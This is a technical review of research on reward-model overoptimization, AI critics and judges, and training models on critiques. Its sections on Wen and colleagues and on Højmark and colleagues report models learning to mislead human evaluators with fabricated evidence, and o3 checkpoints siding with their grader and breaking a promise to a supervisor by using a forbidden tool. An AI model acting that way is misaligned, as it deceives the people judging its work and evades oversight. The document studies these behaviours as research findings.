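According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this effect in reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

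They used two methods of optimization. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves it unchanged, draws $n$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods the gold score rose and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score closely follows

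$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the early gain and $\beta$ sets how fast over-optimization reduces it. Each method has its own values of both. For best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

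Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, the gold score would rise less than the proxy score during optimization, but it would keep rising. The fall suggests a worse problem, such as systematic errors on unusual answers.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The KL penalty in the RLHF objective made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the training early would, but didn't improve the score at any given KL distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

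Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

How far it is safe to optimize depends on how many comparisons there are. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model in which the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, so the most anyone can do with it is to pick the best of those. The expected quality of the best of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm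 of their number. If $K$ is the largest KL divergence allowed, and $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

A developer should therefore increase $K$ roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller $K$ wastes information, and a larger one risks over-optimization. In the simplest case, where every answer is relevant to every prompt, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%.

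The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew about as predicted, far more slowly than the number of comparisons or its square root, although a plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well as the prediction did. They selected and reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model, and they used no human judges. Still, the result is a good reason not to reuse a stopping point from a project with a different amount of data.

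### Answers that convince people without being correct

In these experiments the gold model is right by definition, but human judges can be wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a model trains on a reward with the same weaknesses as people's judgment. They used two 7-billion-parameter models that had already learned from demonstrations.

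One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Its reward model was fitted either to people's judgments of such arguments or to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The other model wrote programs. Its reward was checkable, but designed to be as easy to satisfy as a hurried person. A program only had to pass the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests.

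Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer to a question and ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how their judgments changed. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after reward training.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
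| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They were still making an effort, since they spent slightly longer on programs written after reward training than on those written before it. The arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, and their invented or selectively quoted evidence more convincing. The faulty programs had become harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

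When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. So the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. Evaluators with more time or skill might also have done better. But a developer who tracked only approval would have seen steady progress, and would have needed questions with known answers to notice the problem.

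### Later checkpoints side more with the grader

A model can learn misleading habits without any idea of what is scoring it. It may also learn to work out what its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers during training, will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to get a high score behaves just like one that aims to help its users when the grader rewards what users want.

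To separate the two, the team gave models false beliefs about who wanted what. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and the model's developers prefer the opposite. A second copy read documents with these preferences swapped. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy uses the style that its grader supposedly prefers, and $R_2$ is how often the second copy uses that same style, the gap is

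$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The method mostly gave the right answer for models the team had deliberately trained to please a particular party.

In 14 coding tests of four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, later checkpoints on average sided more with the grader against users, developers and an invented European law. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was strong on some tests but weak or uncertain on others.

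The team also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader wanted the task completed and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when told the grader wanted the task completed, and 24% when told the grader wanted honesty. A late checkpoint broke it 87% and 9% of the time. The late checkpoint had already been breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the large change came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty.

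The team tested several other explanations, including that later checkpoints simply absorb such documents better, and found none that accounted for the results. The experiments concern reinforcement learning for capabilities, not human comparisons in particular. They still matter for critique, because a model that seeks its grader's approval would presumably still seek it when a critic helps the grader. The critic would then have to find flaws in answers that the model had shaped to get past it.

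### Critiques for human judges

Saunders and colleagues ran a version of that test in which human labelers wrote misleading summaries, each with a deliberate but subtle flaw, and other labelers looked for problems. The second group found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help. When they also saw eight model-written critiques, they found it 45% of the time without spending appreciably longer on the task.

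The people who had planted the flaws also checked whether the labelers' critiques were valid. About 71% were valid when labelers saw the model's suggestions and 73% when they didn't, so the suggestions hardly changed the average quality. But labelers submitted more critiques when they had suggestions, which raised the number of invalid ones from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

A critic can help only with the flaws it puts into words. To see how many flaws a model leaves out, Saunders and colleagues used the same model to choose the better of two answers in two ways. In one, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the other, it wrote a critique of each answer, and a person decided how serious the criticism was. For summaries, choosing by the model's estimates gave better answers than choosing by its critiques, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. Among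 artificial tasks, the gap also appeared in logic puzzles, but critiques did better than estimates in addition and reading comprehension.

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI took the gap as a sign that models can detect some problems that they can't or don't articulate. That is worrying if the critic is supposed to expose a model that hides its mistakes. They also mention a more innocent possibility, that the model recognizes a careless labeler's writing style without detecting any particular flaw.

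Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a stronger critic for computer code. CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, learned from comparisons between critiques. Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and the critic was trained with reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained only on unaltered code were much worse, probably because people agreed less about a critique's quality when they didn't know what the bug was.

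CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The main drawback was that the critic invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. A critic that makes more claims is more likely to find a real bug, but also to make a false claim. The team could adjust the balance between real bugs found and false claims by searching among many possible critiques and giving longer ones a bonus, but they didn't know which balance would be best for training.

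Contractors who started from the critic's draft wrote reviews that were about as thorough as the critic's but contained fewer invented bugs, a better combination than either contractors or the critic achieved alone. They often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own.

The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a reviewer had rated flawless, most of which was not code. Where the critic reported a problem, a second person read its critique and agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and the reviewers had just read an argument against them. The 24% figure also means that about three-quarters of the problems the critic reported were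 either false or fairly minor.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a coding model on the improved judgments. They assumed that finding more bugs would lead to a better model, but noted that a critic could introduce its own consistent biases.

### Judges that write a critique before they score

An AI judge can write a critique before giving its verdict. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of AI judges, describes several studies in which written reasoning brought the judges' scores closer to people's. But the reasoning may have little to do with why a verdict is right, since a judge choosing between two answers will be right half the time by guessing.

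Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often this happens. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explain their preferences in writing, to check whether judges that reached the correct verdict had also found the problems that people found. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of its correct verdicts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 34%, and a specialized judge with 7 billion parameters in 44%. The mismatch was rare in mathematics, because a wrong method seldom produces the right number. These models date from 2025, so the newest judges may do better.

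Rewarding a judge only for its verdicts therefore also rewards many bad critiques. The team's alternative is to give the judge

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong,}\\ 1 + \lambda m & \text{if the verdict is right,}\end{cases}$$

where $m$ is 1 if the main points of its critique sufficiently match those of a human critique and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how much the match counts. Another model, GPT-5-mini, does the matching. Most datasets contain no human critiques, so the researchers trained a further model to predict $m$ for the rest of their 164,000 comparisons, and kept updating it as the judge's style changed.

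For a judge with 7 billion parameters, the extra reward raised average accuracy on seven sets of comparisons from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The 63.4% is the mean of the seven published scores; the paper's own overall figure of 64.8% doesn't match them.) A 32-billion-parameter judge trained the same way reached 73.0%, close to GPT-5's 74.6%. The gains in accuracy were modest, but the critiques also improved, and the share of correct verdicts with flawed critiques fell.

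Better critiques also seem to have produced a better model, a link that McAleese and colleagues had to assume. Wang and colleagues used two judges to train copies of the same language model; the judges and the model each had 7 billion parameters. One judge had learned from verdicts alone and the other from verdicts and human critiques. Four AI models, with no human raters, then compared the copies' answers. On average, they preferred the copy trained by the second judge 52% of the time and the other copy 39% of the time, with the rest ties. The preferred copy's answers were shorter, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the difference.

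The human critiques were hard to replace. On 49 examples that the team labelled by hand, GPT-5-mini correctly judged whether a critique was sound 49% of the time on its own and 86% of the time when it could compare the critique with a human one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 73% to 92%. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that adding a second model to check the critic may not help much unless that model has a reliable reference.

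*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI judges for medical text, found that judges don't dependably apply rubrics (written lists of criteria) as rules and often confuse superficial features with quality. Some judges misdescribed the answer, invented flaws or changed the task. The review also warns that a judge may miss the same errors as the model it is judging if both come from the same family.

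### When a wrong critique makes the judge worse

A critic has to find flaws that the judge would have missed, and explain them so that the judge can check the explanation more easily than the answer itself. It also has to leave good answers alone. Consider a judge who accepts or rejects single answers, a share $f$ of which are flawed. Suppose that the critic raises the judge's chance of catching a flawed answer by $c$, and also raises the chance of rejecting a good one by $w$. The judge makes fewer mistakes overall only if

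$$f\,c > (1-f)\,w.$$

Saunders and colleagues measured an improvement from 27% to 45%, so $c$ is 18 percentage points. If half of all answers are flawed, the critic can raise the false rejection rate by up to 18 points before it does more harm than good. If only one answer in ten is flawed, the limit is 2 points. A critic that helps with a weak model could therefore make judgments worse once the model has improved, even if the critic hasn't changed.

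We can learn little about $w$ from the most favourable results for critics, because they come from summaries with planted flaws and code with known bugs. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, also tested correct code. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a correct and a buggy solution to each of more than 700 programming tasks. The models judged whether the code met its description, and in some versions they also had to explain their decision, or explain it and propose a fix. Asking for explanations and fixes made the models misjudge more often, because they rejected correct code for faults that didn't exist.

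The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so a bad explanation can't have caused the verdict. More likely, the request for a fix biased the verdict by implying that something needed fixing. Judges that write their critique first might behave differently, but the result shows that asking for criticism can itself make a judge too harsh.

In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, better-sounding arguments made people approve more wrong answers. This is the best evidence that fluent but false text harms human judgment. The arguments defended answers instead of criticizing them, but a judge who can't check a false defence may well be unable to check a false objection either. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer can look just like a sound critique of a poor one.

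Even measuring the harm requires a reliable judge. *RAudit* (2026) measured the effect of criticism on models' answers as the number of wrong answers that became right minus the number of right answers that became wrong. GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 scored the same 1,000 cases. For some models, critique appeared to help according to one judge and to hurt according to the other.

For code, Jin and Chen propose running tests on both the original program and the critic's corrected version, so that an objection has to correspond to a difference in how the programs behave. Essays and advice can't be tested this way, so the judge still has to be able to check the critic's claim by reading.

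## What does a model learn from training on critiques?

A critique can also train the answering model directly, without a judge turning it into a verdict. The model may learn from an answer revised in response to the critique, or learn to write the critique. Users normally want a good answer straight away, so the measure of success is how good the model's first answer is without a critic's help.

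The critic in these experiments is usually a stronger model or one that has seen the correct solution. When the training works, the benefit might come from the explanation in the critique or from the critic's extra knowledge, which an ordinary demonstration could also have passed on. The most useful experiments therefore compare critiques with another kind of feedback from the same critic.

### Critique before comparison

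Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 short principles and had a model apply them to its own work:

1. Give a helpful assistant a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The assistant recommends an app.
2. Ask the assistant what is harmful about its answer. It writes that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
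3. Ask it to rewrite the answer. The new version advises against the idea.
4. Repeat the critique and revision until there are four revisions, choosing a principle at random each time.
5. Train a base model to imitate the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.
6. Have the resulting model write two answers to each harmful prompt, and have an AI judge pick the one that better fits a principle.
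7. Fit a reward model to these choices and to human comparisons of helpfulness, then use it for reinforcement learning.

Critique comes before the AI comparisons because a model that has imitated the revisions already gives acceptable answers, which shortens the reward stage. But the assistant that wrote the critiques had already learned from human comparisons of helpfulness, so critique isn't the first step in the whole process.

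Human raters judged the model trained only to imitate revisions to be less harmful than the original assistant, but more harmful than a model trained on human comparisons of both helpfulness and harm. After the reward stage, it was less harmful than either. But too much reward training made the model harsh or repetitive, another case of over-optimizing a reward model. It added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to many of its answers.

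The critiques may have contributed little. When Bai and colleagues skipped them and asked for a revision directly, small models produced more harmful revisions, but large models did about equally well with or without critiques. The 52-billion-parameter model often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. For a large model, an instruction to remove harmful content seems to have been nearly enough. The team kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

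### Learning to write the critique

Constitutional AI doesn't train its final model to write critiques, whereas *Critique Fine-Tuning* trains the model to write only critiques. Its 50,000 questions came from educational and quiz websites, and roughly half of the answers to be critiqued were wrong.

A stronger model, GPT-4o, wrote both the critiques and the answers to the same questions that were used for imitation. On six mathematics tests, training on the critiques raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics from 37.8% to 57.1%, while imitating the answers raised it to 50.4%. Accuracy was also higher with critiques than with answers for a general Qwen model of the same size, by 11.8 points, and for a DeepSeek model, by 3.5 points.

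Critiques tend to be longer than answers, but length doesn't explain the result, since training on shorter critiques still gave 55.2%. The critic's ability mattered more. Critiques by the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave 52.0%, barely better than imitating GPT-4o's answers. But the critic didn't have to be perfect, since a check of 50 of GPT-4o's critiques found mistakes in about 20% of them.

Training a model to write critiques can improve its own answers. One likely reason is that a critique of a wrong solution often works through the correct reasoning, so it contains something close to a demonstration alongside the mistake it corrects. However, the training did not make the model good at critiquing its own work. It was slightly less accurate when it checked its solutions and tried again than when it answered once.

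The order of training also mattered. Training on 50,000 good demonstrations from another dataset after the critiques lowered the average from 57.1% to 51.6%, close to the 49.7% from training on the demonstrations alone. Mixing the two from the start gave 54.8%. At this scale, a final stage of imitation undid most of the gain from the critiques.

The advantage over imitation was much less clear when another team tested the method. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, trained models on 4,000 mathematics problems and measured their average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model scored 34.8% after training on critiques and 33.0% after training on demonstrations. But critiques led to lower accuracy than demonstrations (54.2% versus 56.3%) on a newer 8-billion-parameter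 model that had already learned to reason at length. The demonstrations were high-quality solutions, which may have left less for critiques to add.

### Why second attempts improved but first attempts hardly did

An obvious way to use critiques in reward training is to let the model answer, show it a critique, and let it try again. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model as the critic. Call the problem $x$, the first answer $y_0$ and the second answer $y_1$. Ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning maximizes the total reward

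$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y_0) + R(x,y_1)\big].$$

The model writes its first answer, $y_0$, from the problem alone, and its second, $y_1$, after reading the problem, $y_0$ and the critique. Rewarding a good $y_1$ mainly makes that answer more likely when a critique is present. Nothing requires the model to produce the improved answer from the problem alone, so it can get better at following critiques without needing them any less. The objective would stay the same even if meaningless text replaced the critiques.

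Song and colleagues tested two ways of carrying the benefit over to the first answer. In self-distillation, the model learns to give its second answer in response to the original problem, as if it had never seen the critique. The update follows

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y_1) - \bar R_0)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\big],$$

where $\bar R_0$ is the average reward of the first answers and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)$ is the change in the model's parameters that makes $y_1$ more likely. Second answers that beat the first-round average become more likely, and those that fall below it become less likely.

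What the model learns from its second answers depends on which average they are compared with. Suppose two of eight first answers are correct, and the critiques then make all eight second answers correct. A common method would compare each second answer with the average of the second answers. Each would get $1 - 1 = 0$, and the model would learn nothing even though the critiques worked perfectly. Compared with the average of the first answers, each gets $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$.

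The other method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict critiques as well as to earn rewards. It uses the same loss as critique fine-tuning, but the critiques are of the model's own recent answers. A wrong answer then gives the model a paragraph of critique to learn from, as well as a reward of zero.

The table shows how often the model's first answer was correct after each kind of training.

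| Task | Before training | Rewards, one attempt | Rewards, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-tellers and liars | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path through a grid | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary matrix puzzle | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Competition mathematics | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

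Adding a critique and a second attempt to ordinary reward training made a large difference to the first answer on the matrix puzzle, but no real difference on the other three tasks. Both attempts use the same parameters, so improvement on one can carry over to the other, but a developer can't count on it. The two new methods, self-distillation and feedback modelling, helped a great deal with the puzzles and modestly with mathematics. In story writing, an AI judge's average score rose from 6.8 out of 10 with rewards alone to 8.8 with self-distillation and 8.4 with feedback modelling.

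Self-distillation also worked much less well when the model's only feedback was a sentence on whether its answer was correct. But some critiques nearly gave the solution away. In one grid puzzle, the model concluded that no path existed. The critic replied with the coordinates of every square on a path to the goal, and the model's second answer followed them.

A critique like that is nearly a demonstration. The main comparisons did not include a model trained to imitate the 235-billion-parameter critic's own solutions, so they can't separate the benefit of criticism from the benefit of learning from a much stronger model.

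### Problems the model never solves

Critiques could be particularly useful where checkable rewards provide no information. The runs labelled "rewards" in the table used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

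Zhang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model with GRPO and found that it still failed all four attempts on 29% of its own training problems. When they told the model only that its answer was wrong, it corrected itself on 7% of these problems. Adding the correct final answer made no difference. With step-by-step critiques from GPT-4o, it solved 55%. The model evidently needed help with the reasoning that leads to the answer.

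Their method, Critique-GRPO, adds critiques to reward training at these points:

1. Sample a group of answers to a problem and score them.
2. If at least one is correct, continue as usual.
3. If all are wrong, obtain a critique of each and have the model revise its answers.
4. Add a few of the revisions to the group, choosing correct ones where possible.
5. Train on the whole group as if the model had written every answer without a critique.

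For example, if seven answers are wrong and one revision is correct, the average score is one-eighth, so the revision counts for $+0.875$ and each wrong answer for $-0.125$. Without the correct revision, they would all have counted for zero. The method also gives extra weight to words in the revisions to which the model assigns low probability. Training shifts from scores to critique one problem at a time rather than at a single switch point, and it stops using critique on a problem once the model can solve it.

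Critique-GRPO averaged 47.1% accuracy on the eight tests, compared with 42.7% for the better of two versions of GRPO. When the model was told only that its answer was wrong, the average was 44.6%. So nearly half of the improvement came without any explanation, from the model trying again and learning from the attempts that succeeded.

The averages also depend heavily on two small mathematics competitions. Critique-GRPO answered nine more of the 40 questions correctly than GRPO did on one, and two more of the 30 on the other. Because the average gives each test equal weight, those eleven questions account for about four-fifths of the gain.

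Zhang and colleagues also tried using critiques only after reward training had finished. They ran GRPO until it stopped improving, collected critiques of the remaining failures, and trained the model to imitate its successful revisions. This reached 43.2%, compared with 47.1% when critiques were used throughout. The two versions differed in training method as well as timing, since the late version imitated the revisions and the other used them in reinforcement learning. Still, the result does not support saving critique for a separate final stage.

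### Corrected actions or critiques?

The best-controlled comparison of critiques with corrections is a study of agents, which are models that complete a task through a series of actions. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained four models on two simulated jobs. One job was handling requests from airline and retail customers while following company rules. The other, called WebShop, was finding and buying a product that matches a description.

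Each model first attempted every training task 16 times. The model Gemma 4 31B then reviewed the attempts one action at a time. It could see information hidden from those models, such as the correct actions or the product they were supposed to buy. For each mistake, it wrote one sentence explaining the problem and then gave the action to take instead. It wrote the explanations in the first person so that the model being trained could learn them as its own words. A typical one was "I skipped the required verification before updating the reservation".

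Zeng and colleagues then trained copies of each model on the same attempts and reviews, changing only what each copy learned to write after a mistake. One version learned the corrected action, another the critique, and a third the critique followed by the corrected action. The table shows the share of new tasks each version completed without a critic present.

| Job and model | Before training | Corrected action | Critique | Both |
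|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 37.0% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
| Customer service, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 49.3% | 53.2% | 52.1% |
| Customer service, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1% | 67.0% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Customer service, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 57.6% | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1% | 55.9% | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1% | 58.0% | 59.5% | 62.6% |
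| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1% | 57.9% | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3% | 37.1% | 54.8% | 58.9% |

Training on critiques beat training on corrected actions in all eight cases, by 5.0 percentage points on average. Excluding one case, Nemotron on WebShop, lowers the average to 3.1 points. A method closer to DAgger removed the mistake from the record and trained the model to take the corrected action in its place. This did slightly worse on average than leaving the mistake in the record, and 8.4 points worse than training on both the critique and the corrected action.

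The model trained only on critiques never practised the corrected actions for its mistakes, yet it acted better afterwards. A critique often makes the right action obvious, as the sentence about the skipped verification does, so critiques and corrected actions overlap. But a critique also includes the rule that the model broke, which the model can apply to other customers and orders, whereas the corrected action may be useful only for the reservation in question.

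Besides critiques, every version of these models trained, with a low weight, on actions the model had already got right. When the researchers left these actions out of Nemotron's customer-service training, its success rate fell from 60.3% to 53.2%, perhaps because it was then learning only how to respond to mistakes.

Imitating the expert's own attempts gave much less predictable results. On WebShop, the expert, Gemma 4 31B, completed more tasks than any of the three smaller models, but training them on its attempts reduced their success rates to between 15% and 19%, well below where they started. They kept searching for products until they ran out of turns and never bought anything. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models had copied how the expert explores but not how it decides to stop.

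In customer service, by contrast, imitating the expert worked slightly better than critiques for the two smaller Gemma models. An equal mixture of demonstrations and critiques worked better still, reaching 53.7% for E2B and 60.1% for E4B. Nemotron did best with critiques and corrected actions alone. Demonstrations can therefore still be useful despite the collapse on WebShop, but that collapse shows that a teacher's success rate is a poor guide to how useful its demonstrations will be.

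The team also tested whether training on critiques prepares a model for reward training, using only Nemotron and the customer-service tasks. They ran 300 steps of GRPO from three starting points: the original model, a model trained to imitate the expert, and a model trained on critiques and corrected actions. The critique-trained model finished about five points ahead of the other two on new tasks and needed only about 60 steps to match the original model's best result. The imitation-trained model earned higher rewards than the original during training but did no better on new tasks, possibly because it had learned solutions specific to the training tasks.

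That result is encouraging for placing critique before reward training. But Nemotron was the only small model that had clearly done better with critiques than with imitation in customer service, so it was the most favourable choice for this test. Results might have differed for the two smaller Gemma models.

### How much depends on what the critic knows?

A critic can pass on only what it knows or can work out, and in Zeng and colleagues' experiments the critic had seen the solutions. When they withheld the solutions, the three smaller models trained on critiques and corrected actions scored an average of 7.5 points lower on customer service success. The loss was 12.4 points for Gemma 4 E2B but only 2.6 for Nemotron. Simplifying the detailed instructions on how to judge mistakes usually did less harm than withholding the solutions.

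Training on the critic's feedback improved all three models even when the critic hadn't seen the solutions. But the two Gemma models improved more with corrected actions alone from a critic that had seen them, so the critic's access to the solutions helped these models more than a written explanation did. The researchers didn't test corrected actions from the critic that hadn't seen the solutions, so we don't know whether critiques would still do better than corrected actions if neither drew on the solutions.

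The critic doesn't have to be a stronger model. When Gemma 4 31B learned from its own critiques and corrected actions, its success rate rose by 4.3 points in customer service and 7.9 points on WebShop. It saw the solutions only when acting as the critic. After training, all three smaller models also did better on WebShop than the 53.1% that Gemma 4 31B scored without hidden information, so they can't have learned this just by copying what the larger model could do unaided.

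Zhang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. With Critique-GRPO, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 68.1% using its own critiques, almost the same as its 68.3% with another model's. For the 7-billion-parameter base model, a specialized critic of the same size did slightly better than GPT-4o. A critic's accuracy about the particular answer seems to matter more than its overall capability.

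Agents of this size, at least, therefore seem to learn something from critiques that they don't learn from the same critic's corrected actions. A critique states the reason for a correction, and a model can reuse a reason more widely than a single action. But the critic has to be able to supply that reason, and most of these critics either had a stronger model's knowledge or could see the solution.

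Error messages from computer code can serve as critiques. In *LETI*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023) trained models of 350 million and 2 billion parameters on programs the models had written, together with the error messages those programs produced when tested. An error message shows where and how a program failed but doesn't contain a solution. The larger model reached the same performance in fewer than half as many training steps with these messages as with only a pass or fail for each program.

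The benefit was greatest where the error messages were specific. Among 8,000 test programs written by the larger model, the number that crashed because they used an undefined name fell from 810 to 94. Error messages for wrong results contain little information about the cause, and the number of programs that ran but gave the wrong result rose from 3,835 to 4,376. The number that passed every test increased only from 2,266 to 2,415.

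## Can imitation be skipped?

Most of the reward training described so far began with a model that had already imitated demonstrations. Skipping that stage would avoid the need for demonstrations and leave the model free to find methods demonstrators never used. Training base models on fixed sets of comparisons has mostly gone badly, but training them with checkable rewards on answers they generate during training has sometimes worked very well.

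### Splitting a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) asked how a developer who can afford a fixed number of examples should divide them between demonstrations and comparisons. In more than 1,000 training runs, they finetuned Llama and Qwen base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 100 to 20,000 examples. The four tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school math problems. Demonstrations made up all, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none of the examples. The models imitated the demonstrations first and then learned from the comparisons, mainly through DPO.

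With fewer than about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more examples, the models did better when comparisons made up a larger share. On every task except instruction following, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as training on 20,000, three-quarters of them demonstrations.

These figures are based on a demonstration and a comparison costing the same. When GPT-4o produced the mathematics data, a demonstration cost about $0.0023 and a comparison about $0.0011, which strengthens the case for comparisons. At larger budgets, spending most of the money on demonstrations was worthwhile only if they cost much less than comparisons.

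But removing the demonstrations altogether hurt performance. Without them, the smaller models improved little or not at all on any task. The larger ones eventually got better at summarizing and following instructions, but made only modest progress in mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 examples, including either 0, 100 or 1,000 demonstrations. Using demonstrations for up to a tenth of the examples improved results in grade-school mathematics by 15 to 20%. Instruction following improved more gradually.

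### When the reference model has the wrong style

The team attributes this to the base model being a poor reference model for mathematics. It often answers a problem with a single word or phrase, even when prompted for numbered steps. DPO penalizes movement away from the reference model, so it discourages the step-by-step style needed for the task. Training on a few demonstrations first changes the style, so DPO can start from a reference model that already writes out its steps.

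In one test question, one pair of shoes costs $33, a second pair costs twice as much, and a pair of boots costs $5 more than both together. The correct price for the boots is $104. The base model wrote only that the boots cost $200. After training on 10,000 comparisons and no demonstrations, it repeated the same meaningless sum on numbered lines. After training on 1,000 demonstrations alone, it set out the steps properly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. After training on 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons, it got the answer right.

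The researchers read 50 answers from each version and found the same pattern. The model trained only on comparisons did some step-by-step work but didn't learn the required format, and its answers rambled, averaging 568 characters. Answers averaged 446 characters when the model was trained on demonstrations first, close to the 457 in the training data.

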